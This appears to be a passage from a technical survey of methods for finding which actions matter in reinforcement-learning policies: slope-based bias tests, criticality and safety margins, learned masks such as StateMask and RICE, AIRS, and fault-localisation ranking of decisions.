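An optimal policy chooses, in every state, the action with the highest action value. If that action lies inside the permitted range and the action value is smooth, the slope of the action value with respect to the action is zero there, and so is its average over states. An average slope that differs from zero by more than chance would explain therefore shows that the policy is not optimal, and its sign gives the direction in which a small, constant change to the actions would raise the average return. In the example, the slope is negative at every step, so the actions should be lower. Kekić and colleagues found a pendulum policy that needed more negative torque.

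A bias in this sense is a direction of improvement, and it can come from more than one fault. Without the offset, the first-step slope in the example would be −1.3125 instead of −1.75, so the half-steps account for three quarters of the slope and the offset for the rest. An analyst who saw only the slope might remove the offset and think the problem was solved.

The argument also requires the analysis to use the same return that the policy maximises. A policy that is optimal over all 200 steps of a pendulum episode may have a non-zero slope when the analyst counts only the rewards after step 75, because the policy may accept a slightly worse position at step 75 in exchange for better rewards earlier. Discounting during training can cause a similar mismatch.

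### Why action limits break the argument

Suppose the environment in the example clips actions to the range from −0.4 to 0.4. The policy's first action is −0.4, so a shift of −0.1 now leaves the return at −0.61, while a shift of +0.1 still lowers it to −0.798. The slope calculated from these two returns is −0.94, about half the earlier figure.

Even the best policy under these limits appears biased. From position 1 it moves by −0.4, −0.4 and −0.2, reaching 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for a return of −0.40. Shifting the first action by +0.1, to −0.3, changes the positions to 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and lowers the return to −0.58. Shifting it by −0.1 has no effect because the environment limits the move to −0.4. The estimated slope of the return with respect to the first action is therefore −0.9, which suggests that a stronger push to the left would raise the return, although the environment cannot carry it out.

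Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, describe the cause. When the environment clips actions, as with the torque of a motor, the action value is flat beyond each limit. An action at the limit can therefore be the best available even if the value is still rising up to that point. Conversely, a zero slope doesn't show that an action is good. If a policy outputs a torque of 5 when the limit is 2, small changes to it have no effect, so the slope is zero even if the pendulum should be turning the other way.

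*Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) treats clipping as a source of bias in training, because the algorithm attributes the result to an action that the environment never carried out. Fujita and Maeda prove that the usual estimate is unbiased but unnecessarily noisy. The two accounts differ in what they take the estimate to be measuring, since the covariance correctly measures the average effect of attempted shifts in an environment with limits, but not the effect those shifts would have if carried out in full.

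Fujita and Maeda reduce the noise by using the fact that all actions beyond a limit have the same effect. In a diagnosis, their correction would replace each shift that ends at a limit with the average of all the shifts that would have ended there. In the example with limits, the first action already lies on the lower limit, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the analyst would replace every negative first-step shift with about −0.08. The estimate keeps the same average and varies less, but it still cannot distinguish a bias from a limit. To do that, the analyst has to mark the steps at which the policy acts at a limit and examine shifts in each direction separately.

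Some reward functions depend on the action before clipping, for instance to discourage actions far out of range. Fujita and Maeda treat this as a separate case, because a shift past the limit then changes the reward but not the movement.

### When opposite effects cancel

The slope is an average over states, so it can be zero even when the policy has a serious fault. This can happen in the example without the offset, where $a = -0.5x$, if half the episodes start at 1 and half at −1, with no limits on the action.

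| Start | First action shifted by −0.1 | No shift | First action shifted by +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.210 | −0.328 | −0.473 |
| −1 | −0.473 | −0.328 | −0.210 |
| Average | −0.341 | −0.328 | −0.341 |

The policy pushes too weakly in every episode and could earn 0 instead of −0.328. An agent that starts on the right does better with a push to the left (slope −1.3125), and one that starts on the left does better with a push to the right (slope +1.3125). These slopes average to zero, and a shift in either direction lowers the average return, so the policy appears optimal from the bottom row alone.

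Partial cancellation can be more misleading. If 70% of episodes start at 1 and 30% at −1, the slope is −0.525. The sign is correct in that a small constant push to the left would raise the average return, but that push would worsen the episodes that start at −1. Larger steps towards 0 would improve every episode.

The remedy is to let the effect of a shift depend on the state. An analyst can estimate a slope for each group of starting positions, or calculate the covariance between the return and the product $x\,\delta_1$, where $x$ is the starting position. In the example, using this product recovers the missing coefficient of −1.3125. Multiplying actions by a random gain, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their object-fetching robot, would also expose the fault, because a first step 10% longer raises the return from −0.328 to −0.266 for starts on either side.

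These remedies work when the analyst knows which feature of the state separates the groups. Finding that feature is most of the difficulty in a task with many variables and steps. Kekić and colleagues compare their method with an earlier, linear version that gives each variable one weight at each step. The linear version shows only whether a variable helps or hurts on average, and it missed a difference between clockwise and anticlockwise swings in one of their pendulum policies.

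### Recovery

A shift at one step also changes the actions that follow, because the policy reacts to the new state. In the example, the first-step shift of +0.1 leaves the agent 0.1 too far to the right after one step, and the policy then halves that offset at each step, to 0.05 after two steps and 0.025 after three.

An experimenter can measure how much the policy's feedback matters by replaying the recorded actions −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 regardless of the agent's position. The agent then stays 0.1 out of place for the whole episode. A shift of +0.1 gives a return of −0.90 and a shift of −0.1 gives −0.38, so the slope is −2.6. With feedback the slope is −1.75, so the policy's corrections remove about a third of the effect.

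The measured effect of a shift therefore depends on both the action and the policy's later behaviour. A small effect may mean that the action hardly matters or that the policy corrects for the shift well. Replaying the recorded actions in a simulator, so that the policy cannot react, can separate the two explanations over short stretches. It is less useful over long ones. For example, a pendulum balanced upright falls after almost any disturbance if there is no feedback, so nearly every step would appear decisive.

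Recovery also determines how the effects vary over time. If the analyst counted only the last of the three rewards, the slopes would be −0.15, −0.3 and −0.6. The first action would appear the least important, although it has the largest effect on the full return.

### Policies with memory

Some policies use a recurrent network, whose internal numbers carry information from step to step as a memory. Their action depends on the current observation and this memory, so the state $S_t$ in the formula for the slope has to include both. An experimenter who rewinds an episode has to restore the memory as well as the physical state. A shift can affect the return by changing the memory as well as by moving the system, and the changed memory can influence actions long after the physical disturbance has gone.

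Early tests in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) show how strongly such a memory can shape recovery. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent policy in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered hand, while varying properties such as the cube's size and the strength of gravity. They then ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Each version of the test introduced one of three disturbances after the 10th and 30th flips: erasing the policy's memory, drawing new physical properties at random, or disabling a random joint. For each flip they recorded the average time taken and the probability of failure.

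Without any disturbance, the first flip was the slowest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. Erasing the policy's memory made the next flip slower again, and then the times fell as before. Because the physics had not changed, the delay came from the lost information. It was smaller than the delay at the start of a trial, probably because the hand already held the cube in a good position. Few trials failed after the memory was erased. Changing the physical properties caused a similar delay but more failures. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy continued to act as if the old properties applied.

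After a joint broke, the failure rate jumped and then declined, but never quite fell to the rate in trials where the joint was broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the memory may have become harder to change, or that the policy may have had too few flips to catch up.

The average times include only trials that completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, the difficult trials would have dropped out along the way, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up. The same problem arises in any perturbation experiment where failure ends the episode.

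To check what the memory contained, the researchers trained a small network to predict physical properties from it. At the start of an episode, the predictions were close to guesswork. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but reached only 50–60% for its mass.

Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the memory, the physics and the hand, but did not add recorded shifts to the actions, so their results are indirect evidence about action perturbation. They suggest that a policy with memory may respond to random shifts as it would to a faulty motor, and adapt to them during the episode. A slope measured late in the episode would then describe a policy that had already adapted to the shifts. An experimenter can check for this by applying the same shift in two sets of episodes, one with earlier shifts and one without, and comparing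 its effect on the return.

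## Randomising a few steps to find the moments that matter

A slope describes the effect of a slightly different action, but many policies choose among a few discrete actions, such as moving a paddle up or down. For these policies, an experimenter can replace the chosen actions with random ones for a few steps and measure how much return the agent loses. In Pong, a video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth, random moves do no harm while the ball flies towards the opponent, but they can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

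### Criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a measurable quantity. They define the *criticality* of step $t$, for $n$ random steps, as

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma], \qquad R_\gamma = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The perturbed policy $\pi'(t,n)$ follows $\pi$ except at the $n$ steps from $t$ to $t+n-1$, where it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the one $\pi$ would choose. Criticality has the same units as the reward, so a value of 0.5 in Pong means an average loss of half a point.

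In an invented example, an agent has four actions, and only one of them returns the ball. Winning the point is worth 1 and losing it −1, so a random choice earns −0.5 on average. The criticality is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 if the policy picks the correct action and −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 if it picks a wrong one. A list of the most critical steps would therefore include this situation only when the policy handled it well. A negative value means that random actions do better than the policy, which is clear evidence of a mistake. A milder mistake can still have a positive value, because the average random action may be worse.

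Grushin and colleagues considered comparing random actions with an optimal policy instead. Criticality would then depend only on the situation, but finding an optimal policy is often impractical. They also rejected the variance of the return under random actions as a measure of criticality, using an example with 21 actions in which the policy's choice earns 100.

| Rewards of the other 20 actions | Average loss from a random action | Variance of the reward |
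|---|---|---|
| All −100 | 190 | 1,814 |
| Evenly spread from −100 to 90 | 100 | 3,667 |

Ignoring the policy costs more in the first row, although the variance is higher in the second.

### Replaying from a saved state

To measure criticality, Grushin and colleagues run an episode to step $t$ and save the simulator's state. They let the policy continue and record the discounted reward. Then they return to the saved state, take $n$ random actions, let the policy resume and record the discounted reward again. They repeat this with new random actions and subtract the average reward of the randomised runs from the reward of the undisturbed run. Every run starts from the same saved state, so nothing that happened before step $t$ can explain the difference.

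The procedure assumes a deterministic environment and a simulator that can save its state. If the environment involves chance, the experimenter has to average the undisturbed reward over several runs too. If a deterministic simulator cannot save its state, the experimenter can replay the recorded actions from the start of the episode. The procedure fails if neither assumption holds.

Pong has six actions, so there are about $8 \times 10^{24}$ possible sequences of 32 actions, and the experimenter can try only a sample. Grushin and colleagues run at least ten trials for each measurement and continue until the 95% confidence interval is within 0.2 reward units of the average. This takes about 100 trials if the loss typically varies by one unit between trials. They also end each run after 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards should account for only about 1% of the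 loss, provided the disturbance doesn't have unusually large effects that late.

They measured four agents, two for Pong and two for Beamrider, a shooting game. For each agent they ran 1,000 episodes, picked one step in each and tried six values of $n$ from 1 to 32, which made 24,000 measurements in total. These took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Episodes can last thousands of steps, so measuring every step of even a few episodes would take a lot of computing time.

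### Stand-ins and safety margins

Simulations like these are too slow to run while an agent is working. A faster option is to use numbers that the agent's network already produces. Grushin and colleagues adapt an earlier measure, the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. For agents trained with the A3C algorithm, which output action probabilities, they take the gap between the largest and smallest log-probability. For APE-X agents, which output an estimated value for each action, they take the gap between the highest and lowest estimate. A large gap indicates that the choice matters, by the network's estimates. These measures take almost no extra computation, but they require access to the network's outputs.

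The gap does not directly indicate how much reward is at stake, so the researchers calibrate it against measured criticality. Because most steps have small gaps, they pick half of the 1,000 steps at random and choose the other half to cover the range of gaps evenly. The random half helps them find false negatives, which are steps where the gap is small but random actions lose a lot of reward. They drop the 5% of steps with the largest gaps, because the data there are too sparse, and smooth the rest into a distribution of criticality for each gap size $p$. The 95th percentile of that distribution, $b(p,n)$, is a cautious estimate of the loss from $n$ random actions.

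The *safety margin* is the number of random actions the agent can take before this estimate exceeds a loss $\zeta$ that the user is willing to accept:

$$s(p,\zeta) = \max\{\,n : b(p,n') \le \zeta \ \text{ for every tested } n' \le n\,\}$$

For example, suppose that the estimates for one gap size are as follows.

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

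A user who accepts a loss of 0.5 gets a margin of 4, and one who accepts a loss of 1 gets a margin of 8. The real margin for a loss of 0.5 could be as high as 7, because the experiment did not test 5, 6 or 7 random actions.

A margin of 4 means that, in about 95% of steps with a similar gap, four random actions lose no more than 0.5 on average. A single unlucky sequence of four random actions, or four deliberately bad ones, could lose much more.

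The researchers calculated the percentiles from 760 steps and tested them on 200 others. The loss stayed within the estimate in 93% to 100% of test cases, depending on the game, agent and number of random actions. However, few steps have any particular gap size, and the researchers roughly calculate that the true rate could be 8 to 10 percentage points below the intended 95%.

Longer disturbances did not always cause larger losses. For the APE-X agent in Pong, 32 random actions often led to a lower 95th-percentile loss than 16. The random actions seemed to disrupt the agent's play, and it sometimes lost a second point after they had ended. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

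### Warning before a loss

Grushin and colleagues calculated the average safety margin of Beamrider agents shortly before they were destroyed in 100 episodes. The agents scored about 7,000 points per episode, an intermediate level of skill.

| Agent | Accepted loss | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
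| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |

The A3C agent's margin was already far below its average four steps before destruction, but the APE-X agent's was still about average. The margins fell even though criticality may be low when the agent's own choice destroys it. The researchers attribute this to the network having learned from similar situations that the choice matters, which makes the gap large even when the agent chooses badly.

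The gap just before destruction was among the largest 5% of all gaps in 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of APE-X's, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. They did not test this with a supervisor, and a warning one step before destruction may come too late to help.

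### Learning where random actions do no harm

Instead of measuring one step at a time, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network to find all the unimportant steps at once. At each step, this *mask* outputs $m_t = 0$ to leave the policy's action $a_t$ alone or $m_t = 1$ to replace it with a different, randomly chosen action. If $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\pi$ the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ the same policy under a mask with weights $\theta$, the objective is

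$$\min_\theta \; |\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c$$

The mask must randomise at least a fraction $c$ of the steps while changing the total reward as little as possible. Without this minimum, it could keep the reward unchanged by never randomising any steps. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask does not randomise it. The method is black-box because it only needs to observe the agent's inputs and query its actions.

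Cheng and colleagues train the mask by reinforcement learning, treating the unchanged policy as part of the environment. Because the objective uses an absolute value, training raises the masked agent's reward when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, so the reward can oscillate around the target without settling. They show that the gap between the two agents' rewards cannot grow if the masked agent's reward never falls and never rises by more than twice the current shortfall. If the original agent earns 100 and the masked one 90, the next version has to earn between 90 and 110. The training algorithm approximately enforces these limits, and the gap shrank steadily in all ten games they tried.

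These games ranged from CartPole and the pendulum to Connect 4, the strategy game StarCraft II and DouDizhu, a Chinese card game. The masked agents' rewards differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average, from 0% in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu. A mask that randomised nothing would also give a difference of 0%, so the differences are informative only alongside the share of steps randomised. The training objective can include a bonus for randomising more steps, but the researchers set the bonus's weight to zero in five of the ten games, including CartPole.

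The steps that the mask leaves alone are often plausible choices for the important ones. In Pong, they are the steps where the ball approaches the agent's paddle. In the pendulum, they are the steps near the upright position, where a few random torques can topple the pendulum, while steps with a large angle count as unimportant. But a policy that swings too weakly and reaches the top late might well produce the same result, even though its fault lies in the swing.

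Because the objective concerns only the total reward, opposite effects can cancel. Suppose that randomising one step would avoid a blunder and gain 10 points, while randomising another would replace a good move and lose 10. The mask can randomise both without changing the total, so both count as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In *RICE*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) simplify the training by assuming that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than the policy's own. The masked agent can then never earn more than the original, so minimising the difference between their rewards is the same as maximising the masked agent's reward. The team adds a small bonus for each randomised step and trains the mask with a standard algorithm. Training took 16.8% less time on average than StateMask's, and the explanations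 scored about as well.

The assumption fails when the policy makes a mistake. In the Pong example, the policy picks a wrong action, and a random one would raise the reward. A mask trained to maximise reward would therefore randomise that step and label it unimportant. StateMask had already compared its objective with one that only maximises the masked agent's reward, and its own gave more faithful explanations for policies that were not well trained. An analyst looking for the causes of failure is usually studying such a policy.

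### Learning from unaltered episodes

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, avoid randomising actions while they learn which steps matter. They record ordinary episodes and train networks to predict the final reward $r$ from the sequence of states. A recurrent network summarises the states up to step $i$ as $x_i$, and the prediction is

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \theta(x_i)\, g(x_i) + b$$

where $\theta$ and $g$ are neural networks and $b$ is a constant. The size of $\theta(x_i)$ is the importance of step $i$. Because $\theta$ depends on the states, each episode has its own set of weights. The researchers also filter out steps whose states have little correlation with the reward.

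In a driving simulator, training took only about 13 minutes, and explaining 500 episodes took another 26 seconds. But the weights describe associations in the recorded episodes, so they are subject to the same confounding that makes recorded runs misleading. Suppose a car steers badly at step 280 and ends up on the verge at step 300. The state at step 300 may predict the poor reward better than the state at step 280, even though the mistake happened at step 280.

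The weights also don't indicate whether a different action would help or hurt, so Yu and colleagues tested this in selfish mining, a cheating strategy in which a cryptocurrency miner hides newly found blocks. They took the five states that AIRS most often ranked as important and replaced the agent's action with a random alternative each time it reached one of them. The average reward rose for two of the states and fell for the other three.

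Changing the action at a single step can also expose a mistake. Another of their agents simulated an attacker spreading through a computer network. In one failed episode, AIRS rated a step in the middle as the most important. When Yu and colleagues replaced the action at that step with a random one and let the policy continue, the attacker took over the whole network. The original agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled. They traced this to two potential bugs in the reward function of Microsoft's network simulator, and Microsoft's security team acknowledged their findings.

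Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, need even less information. They train one network to predict an episode's return from its video frames, without any record of the actions, and a second network to choose the important frames. The chosen frames should be few and sufficient to predict the return, and the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it. They tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a ball. Training the second network on all three requirements gave an F-1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly marked frames) 16% higher than training it only to choose sufficient frames.

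Experimenters can't run an environment with frames missing from the video, so Liu and colleagues have to rely on the predictor's output for the shortened episode. By this measure, a frame can be important just because it reveals the outcome. For example, a frame showing the ball already past the paddle perfectly predicts a lost point, but no action at that moment could save the point.

### The usual test and its circularity

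Researchers commonly test these rankings by randomising the steps a method ranks highest and measuring the change in reward. The StateMask researchers adopted their version from the paper that introduced EDGE, the reward-prediction method. They find the longest unbroken run of steps among the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of an episode, replay the episode to the start of that run, act at random until its end and let the policy finish. The *fidelity score* is

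$$F = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where $d$ is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the randomised run and $L$ the length of the episode. Dividing by length prevents a method from winning simply by marking more steps. Randomising 10 steps out of 200 and changing the reward by 40% of the maximum scores $\log(0.4/0.05) = 2.08$. Randomising 40 steps and changing it by 60% scores only 1.10.

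StateMask had the highest score in all ten games, ahead of EDGE, Value-max and LazyMDP. Value-max ranks steps by the agent's estimate of the state's value, and LazyMDP ranks them by the gap between the best action's estimated value and the average. The researchers also attacked the agents at the steps each method ranked highest. The table gives the average change in winning rate, in percentage points, over 500 games, repeated three times. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated humanoid has to run past an opponent.

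| Game | Share of steps attacked | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | −71.1 | −70.1 | −62.6 | −86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | −11.7 | −61.9 | −61.9 | −61.9 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| StarCraft II | 30% | −97.0 | −97.0 | −97.0 | −97.0 |

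The attack distinguishes the methods best when it covers few steps, because when it covers 30% of them, the StarCraft II agent loses nearly every game whichever method chose the steps.

Yu and colleagues divide the change in reward from randomising the steps a method picks by the change from randomising steps picked by chance, so a ratio above 1 means the method beats chance. AIRS had the highest ratio in every application, but every method's ratio fell below 1 when the researchers randomised six steps in selfish mining or 30% of the steps in driving. They suggest that a long run of random actions ends these episodes early wherever it occurs.

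For StateMask, the test is partly circular. The mask is trained to find steps that can be randomised without changing the reward, and the test randomises the other steps to see whether the reward changes. A good score shows that the training worked and that the result carries over to new episodes. The rival methods were not trained to predict the effect of random actions, so the comparison favours StateMask. The comparison is fair if "important" means that randomising a step lowers the reward, but a better score does not show that the steps explain why the policy fails. The test is more independent for AIRS, because its training data contain no randomised actions. Another independent check is whether retraining from the marked steps improves a policy more than retraining from random ones.

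The test also examines only the steps a method ranks highest, so it can miss critical steps that the method ranks low, as Grushin and colleagues point out. A stricter test would use paired runs to measure criticality at both high- and low-ranked steps, as they did when calibrating their stand-ins.

The evidence for learned masks also comes from a small group of researchers. Xinyu Xing co-authored the papers that introduced EDGE, AIRS, StateMask and RICE, so RICE's agreement with StateMask's scores is not an independent replication. In StateMask's user study, 41 people watched videos of a simulated penalty shootout and chose which of four methods' explanations best matched their intuition. Of these, 71% chose StateMask's for a near-optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. Matching intuition is a doubtful standard for a flawed agent, because its failures may have causes that viewers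 do not expect.

### When steps matter only together

Suppose a robot passes a key at step 10 and again at step 20, and its policy picks up the key on the second pass if it missed it on the first. Randomising either step alone doesn't stop the robot getting the key, so the criticality of a single random action is zero at both steps. Randomising both usually does. StateMask can randomise only one of the steps without losing the key, so it would have to mark one as important and the other as unimportant, and the choice could depend on chance events in training. Detecting this kind of backup requires perturbing many different combinations of steps, for example by switching off random subsets of the policy's decisions.

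## Replacing decisions with a default action to rank them

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Sun and colleagues (2020) replace a random subset of a policy's decisions with a default action in each episode, then rank states by how much the policy's decisions in them contribute to success. In their main experiments, the default action is to repeat the agent's last action. They suspected that many trained policies are needlessly complex, and that the default action would do almost as well in most states.

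### Borrowing from software testing

The ranking comes from spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique for finding bugs in programs. A tool runs the program on a set of tests and records which lines of code each test executes and whether the test passes. Lines executed often in failed tests and rarely in passed ones get a high "suspiciousness" score, and the programmer inspects the highest-scoring lines first. Pouget and colleagues treat a state like a line of code and an episode like a test. A state counts as "executed" if the policy chose the action there and "not executed" if the default action replaced it.

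Each episode starts with every state assigned to the policy. The first time the agent reaches a state, the experimenter switches that state to the default action with probability $\mu$, the *mutation rate*, and the result holds for the rest of the episode. The episode passes if its return reaches a chosen threshold and fails otherwise. Testing every subset of states would be impractical, because even 20 states have more than a million subsets. Drawing at random during the episode samples from these subsets and avoids draws for states the agent doesn't visit.

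Because each draw is random, any difference in pass rates between the policy and the default action in a state comes from the change of control, apart from chance. The difference is averaged over episodes in which the default action also controls some other states, so the method can detect decisions that back each other up. For example, the robot that passes a key twice can pick it up either time. Suppose the default action never picks up the key and $\mu$ is 0.2. The robot always gets the key when the policy controls the first pass, but in only 80% of episodes when the default action does, because the policy must then control the second pass. The same holds for the second pass, so both steps show a loss of 20 percentage points.

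The method works best with similar numbers of passes and failures, so Pouget and colleagues adjusted the mutation rate and the threshold to produce them. They used a rate of 0.4 for CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps, and 0.2 for MiniGrid, a set of small mazes, and for Atari video games. The threshold hides some effects. If it is 200 points, for example, a decision that raises the return from 250 to 300 doesn't change the counts. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that states appearing only after the agent has reached the threshold will look unimportant.

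The counts also require the agent to reach the same state many times. Video-game images almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers shrink each one to 18 × 14 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness and treat the shrunken images that match as one state. For CartPole, they round the position, angle and speeds and drop their signs, which merges a pole leaning left with one leaning right.

### Scoring a state

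For each state, the analyst counts four kinds of episode among those that visited it.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in charge of the state | $a_{ep}$ | $a_{ef}$ |
| Default action in charge of the state | $a_{np}$ | $a_{nf}$ |

Pouget and colleagues take four scoring formulas from software testing. They print them in their bug-finding form, in which a state scores high if episodes fail when the policy is in charge there. Ranking decisions by how much they help requires swapping pass and fail, which gives

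$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ep}}{\sqrt{(a_{ep}+a_{np})(a_{ep}+a_{ef})}} \qquad \text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}{\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}+\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}$$

$$\text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}+a_{ef}+\dfrac{10000\,a_{np}\,a_{ef}}{a_{ep}}} \qquad \text{Wong-II} = a_{ep}-a_{ef}$$

In an invented example, an agent has to find a gap in a wall and reach a goal behind it. The analyst has 1,000 episodes that reached each of three states, with a mutation rate of 0.2.

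| State | Policy in charge (passed / failed) | Default in charge (passed / failed) | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the gap | 560 / 240 | 20 / 180 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.0065 | 320 |
| Straight corridor | 464 / 336 | 116 / 84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 128 |
| Last square before the goal | 760 / 40 | 190 / 10 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.0075 | 720 |

The policy's decision at the turn is important, because 70% of episodes pass with the policy's action and only 10% with the default action. In the corridor, 58% pass either way, so the policy's decision there is unimportant. All four formulas rank the turn above the corridor.

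Three of the formulas rank the last square first, even though 95% of episodes pass whether the agent follows the policy or takes the default action there. The agent reaches that square only in episodes that are already going well, and those formulas give higher scores to states that appear in successful episodes. Tarantula gives 0.5 to any state where switching to the default action doesn't change the pass rate, whatever that rate is. Subtracting the two pass rates would also separate the turn, where they differ by 60 percentage points, from the other two states, where they don't differ.

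Tarantula's bug-finding form equals 1 minus the version above, so reading the same list from the bottom gives the states where the policy's action is most strongly associated with failure. A score below 0.5 means that episodes pass more often when the default action replaces the policy in that state, so an analyst who wants to know why a policy fails should start with those states.

### Restoring only the top-ranked states

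Nobody knows the true importance of each state in a large task, so Pouget and colleagues test a ranking by building *pruned policies*. A pruned policy follows the original one in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else, without retraining. They start with the default action in every state, restore the original policy's actions in order of state rank, and record how many states the policy needs to recover 90% of its original return. For Atari games, they scale returns so that a random policy scores 0% and the original policy scores 100%.

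The baseline for comparison restores states in random order. The paper also reports the share of steps at which the original policy still chooses the action, because a small share of states can account for most of an episode's steps. The table gives both figures at the 90% mark, as percentages.

| Task | States restored, ranked | States restored, random order | Steps under the policy, ranked | Steps under the policy, random order |
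|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 |
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| Krull | 75 | 99 | 35 | 98 |
| Space Invaders | 30 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Demon Attack | 20 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

In CartPole, the policy needs to make fewer than a quarter of the decisions, and the agent repeats its previous action the rest of the time. Space Invaders looks similar if one counts states, but the pruned policy still makes 93% of the decisions, so pruning has hardly simplified it. Of the 23 Atari games, 17 reached the 90% mark, and in 13 of those the policy still chose the action on at least 84% of steps.

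In the other six games, the pruned policy never reached 90% of the original performance, even with every ranked state restored. It takes the default action in any state that did not appear during the ranking. In Boxing, about 75% of the states it visited were new, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance. A coarser description of the state reduces this problem. When the researchers described Breakout only by the positions of the ball and paddle, the original policy had to be restored in 40% of the states instead of 10%, but it chose the action on 41% of steps instead of 54%.

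The comparison somewhat favours the ranking, because Pouget and colleagues report the best of the four formulas at each point but have no such choice for the random order. This advantage is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 21% against 79% in Pong.

They also tried restoring the most frequently visited states first. This recovers the return after few states, but those states fill most of the episode, so the agent rarely takes the default action. Frequency is an especially poor guide to importance in CartPole because the pole is usually near the centre, while the policy's decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling.

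Pouget and colleagues ranked states using a CartPole policy with a perfect average return of 200, then compared its actions with those of a policy whose training they had stopped early, at an average return of 97. The two policies agreed on about 80% of actions in the top 10% of states but only about 64% overall. The weaker policy had learned most of the important decisions, and its faults were mainly in lower-ranked states. A ranking made from a good policy therefore identifies the decisions that success depends on, which may not be the ones a failing policy gets wrong.

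### The default decides what "important" means

Repeating the last action is a good substitute wherever the same action is right for many steps in a row. In MiniGrid, squares where the agent has to turn therefore rank as more important than those where it walks straight ahead. If the agent has to walk ten squares along a corridor, only the first step forward requires a decision, and repeating that action covers the other nine. If the default is a random action instead, the agent may go the wrong way at any of the ten steps, so all of them become more important, even though the policy and the corridor are the same.

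Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with a random default action. In the version published in 2021, they specify that the agent draws the random action once for each state and reuses it on every return to that state. The table compares the percentage of the original policy needed to recover 90% of the return with each default.

| Task | States restored, repeat last action | States restored, random action | Steps under the policy, repeat last action | Steps under the policy, random action |
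|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49 | 51 | 76 | 72 |
| CartPole | 31 | 41 | 22 | 61 |
| Pong | 21 | 40 | 42 | 96 |
| Breakout | 10 | 37 | 54 | 95 |
| Phoenix | 30 | 20 | 97 | 71 |
| Q*bert | 40 | Never reached 90% | 84 | Never reached 90% |

They describe the results as similar or slightly worse and conclude that the choice of default does not affect their findings. That holds for their main claim, since ranked states still recover the return sooner than states in random order, but not for statements about a particular policy. The first set of results suggests that the Pong policy makes many needless decisions, while the second suggests that it makes almost none.

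The default can also affect which states the analyst can merge. Pouget and colleagues could merge left-leaning and right-leaning poles because repeating the last action treats the two sides alike. A default that always pushed right would rescue a pole leaning right and topple one leaning left, so the merged state would mix a case that needs the policy with one that doesn't.

The right default depends on the question being asked. For a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest driving straight ahead as the default and a crash as the failure. The ranking then shows which of the policy's decisions did most to prevent or cause a crash, compared with driving straight. They allow the default to be anything from a single action to a complete policy.

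### Decisions that matter only together

A score for each state cannot show which states work together. The two chances to pick up the key have the same score, but two unrelated decisions that each lowered the pass rate by 20 points would also have the same score.

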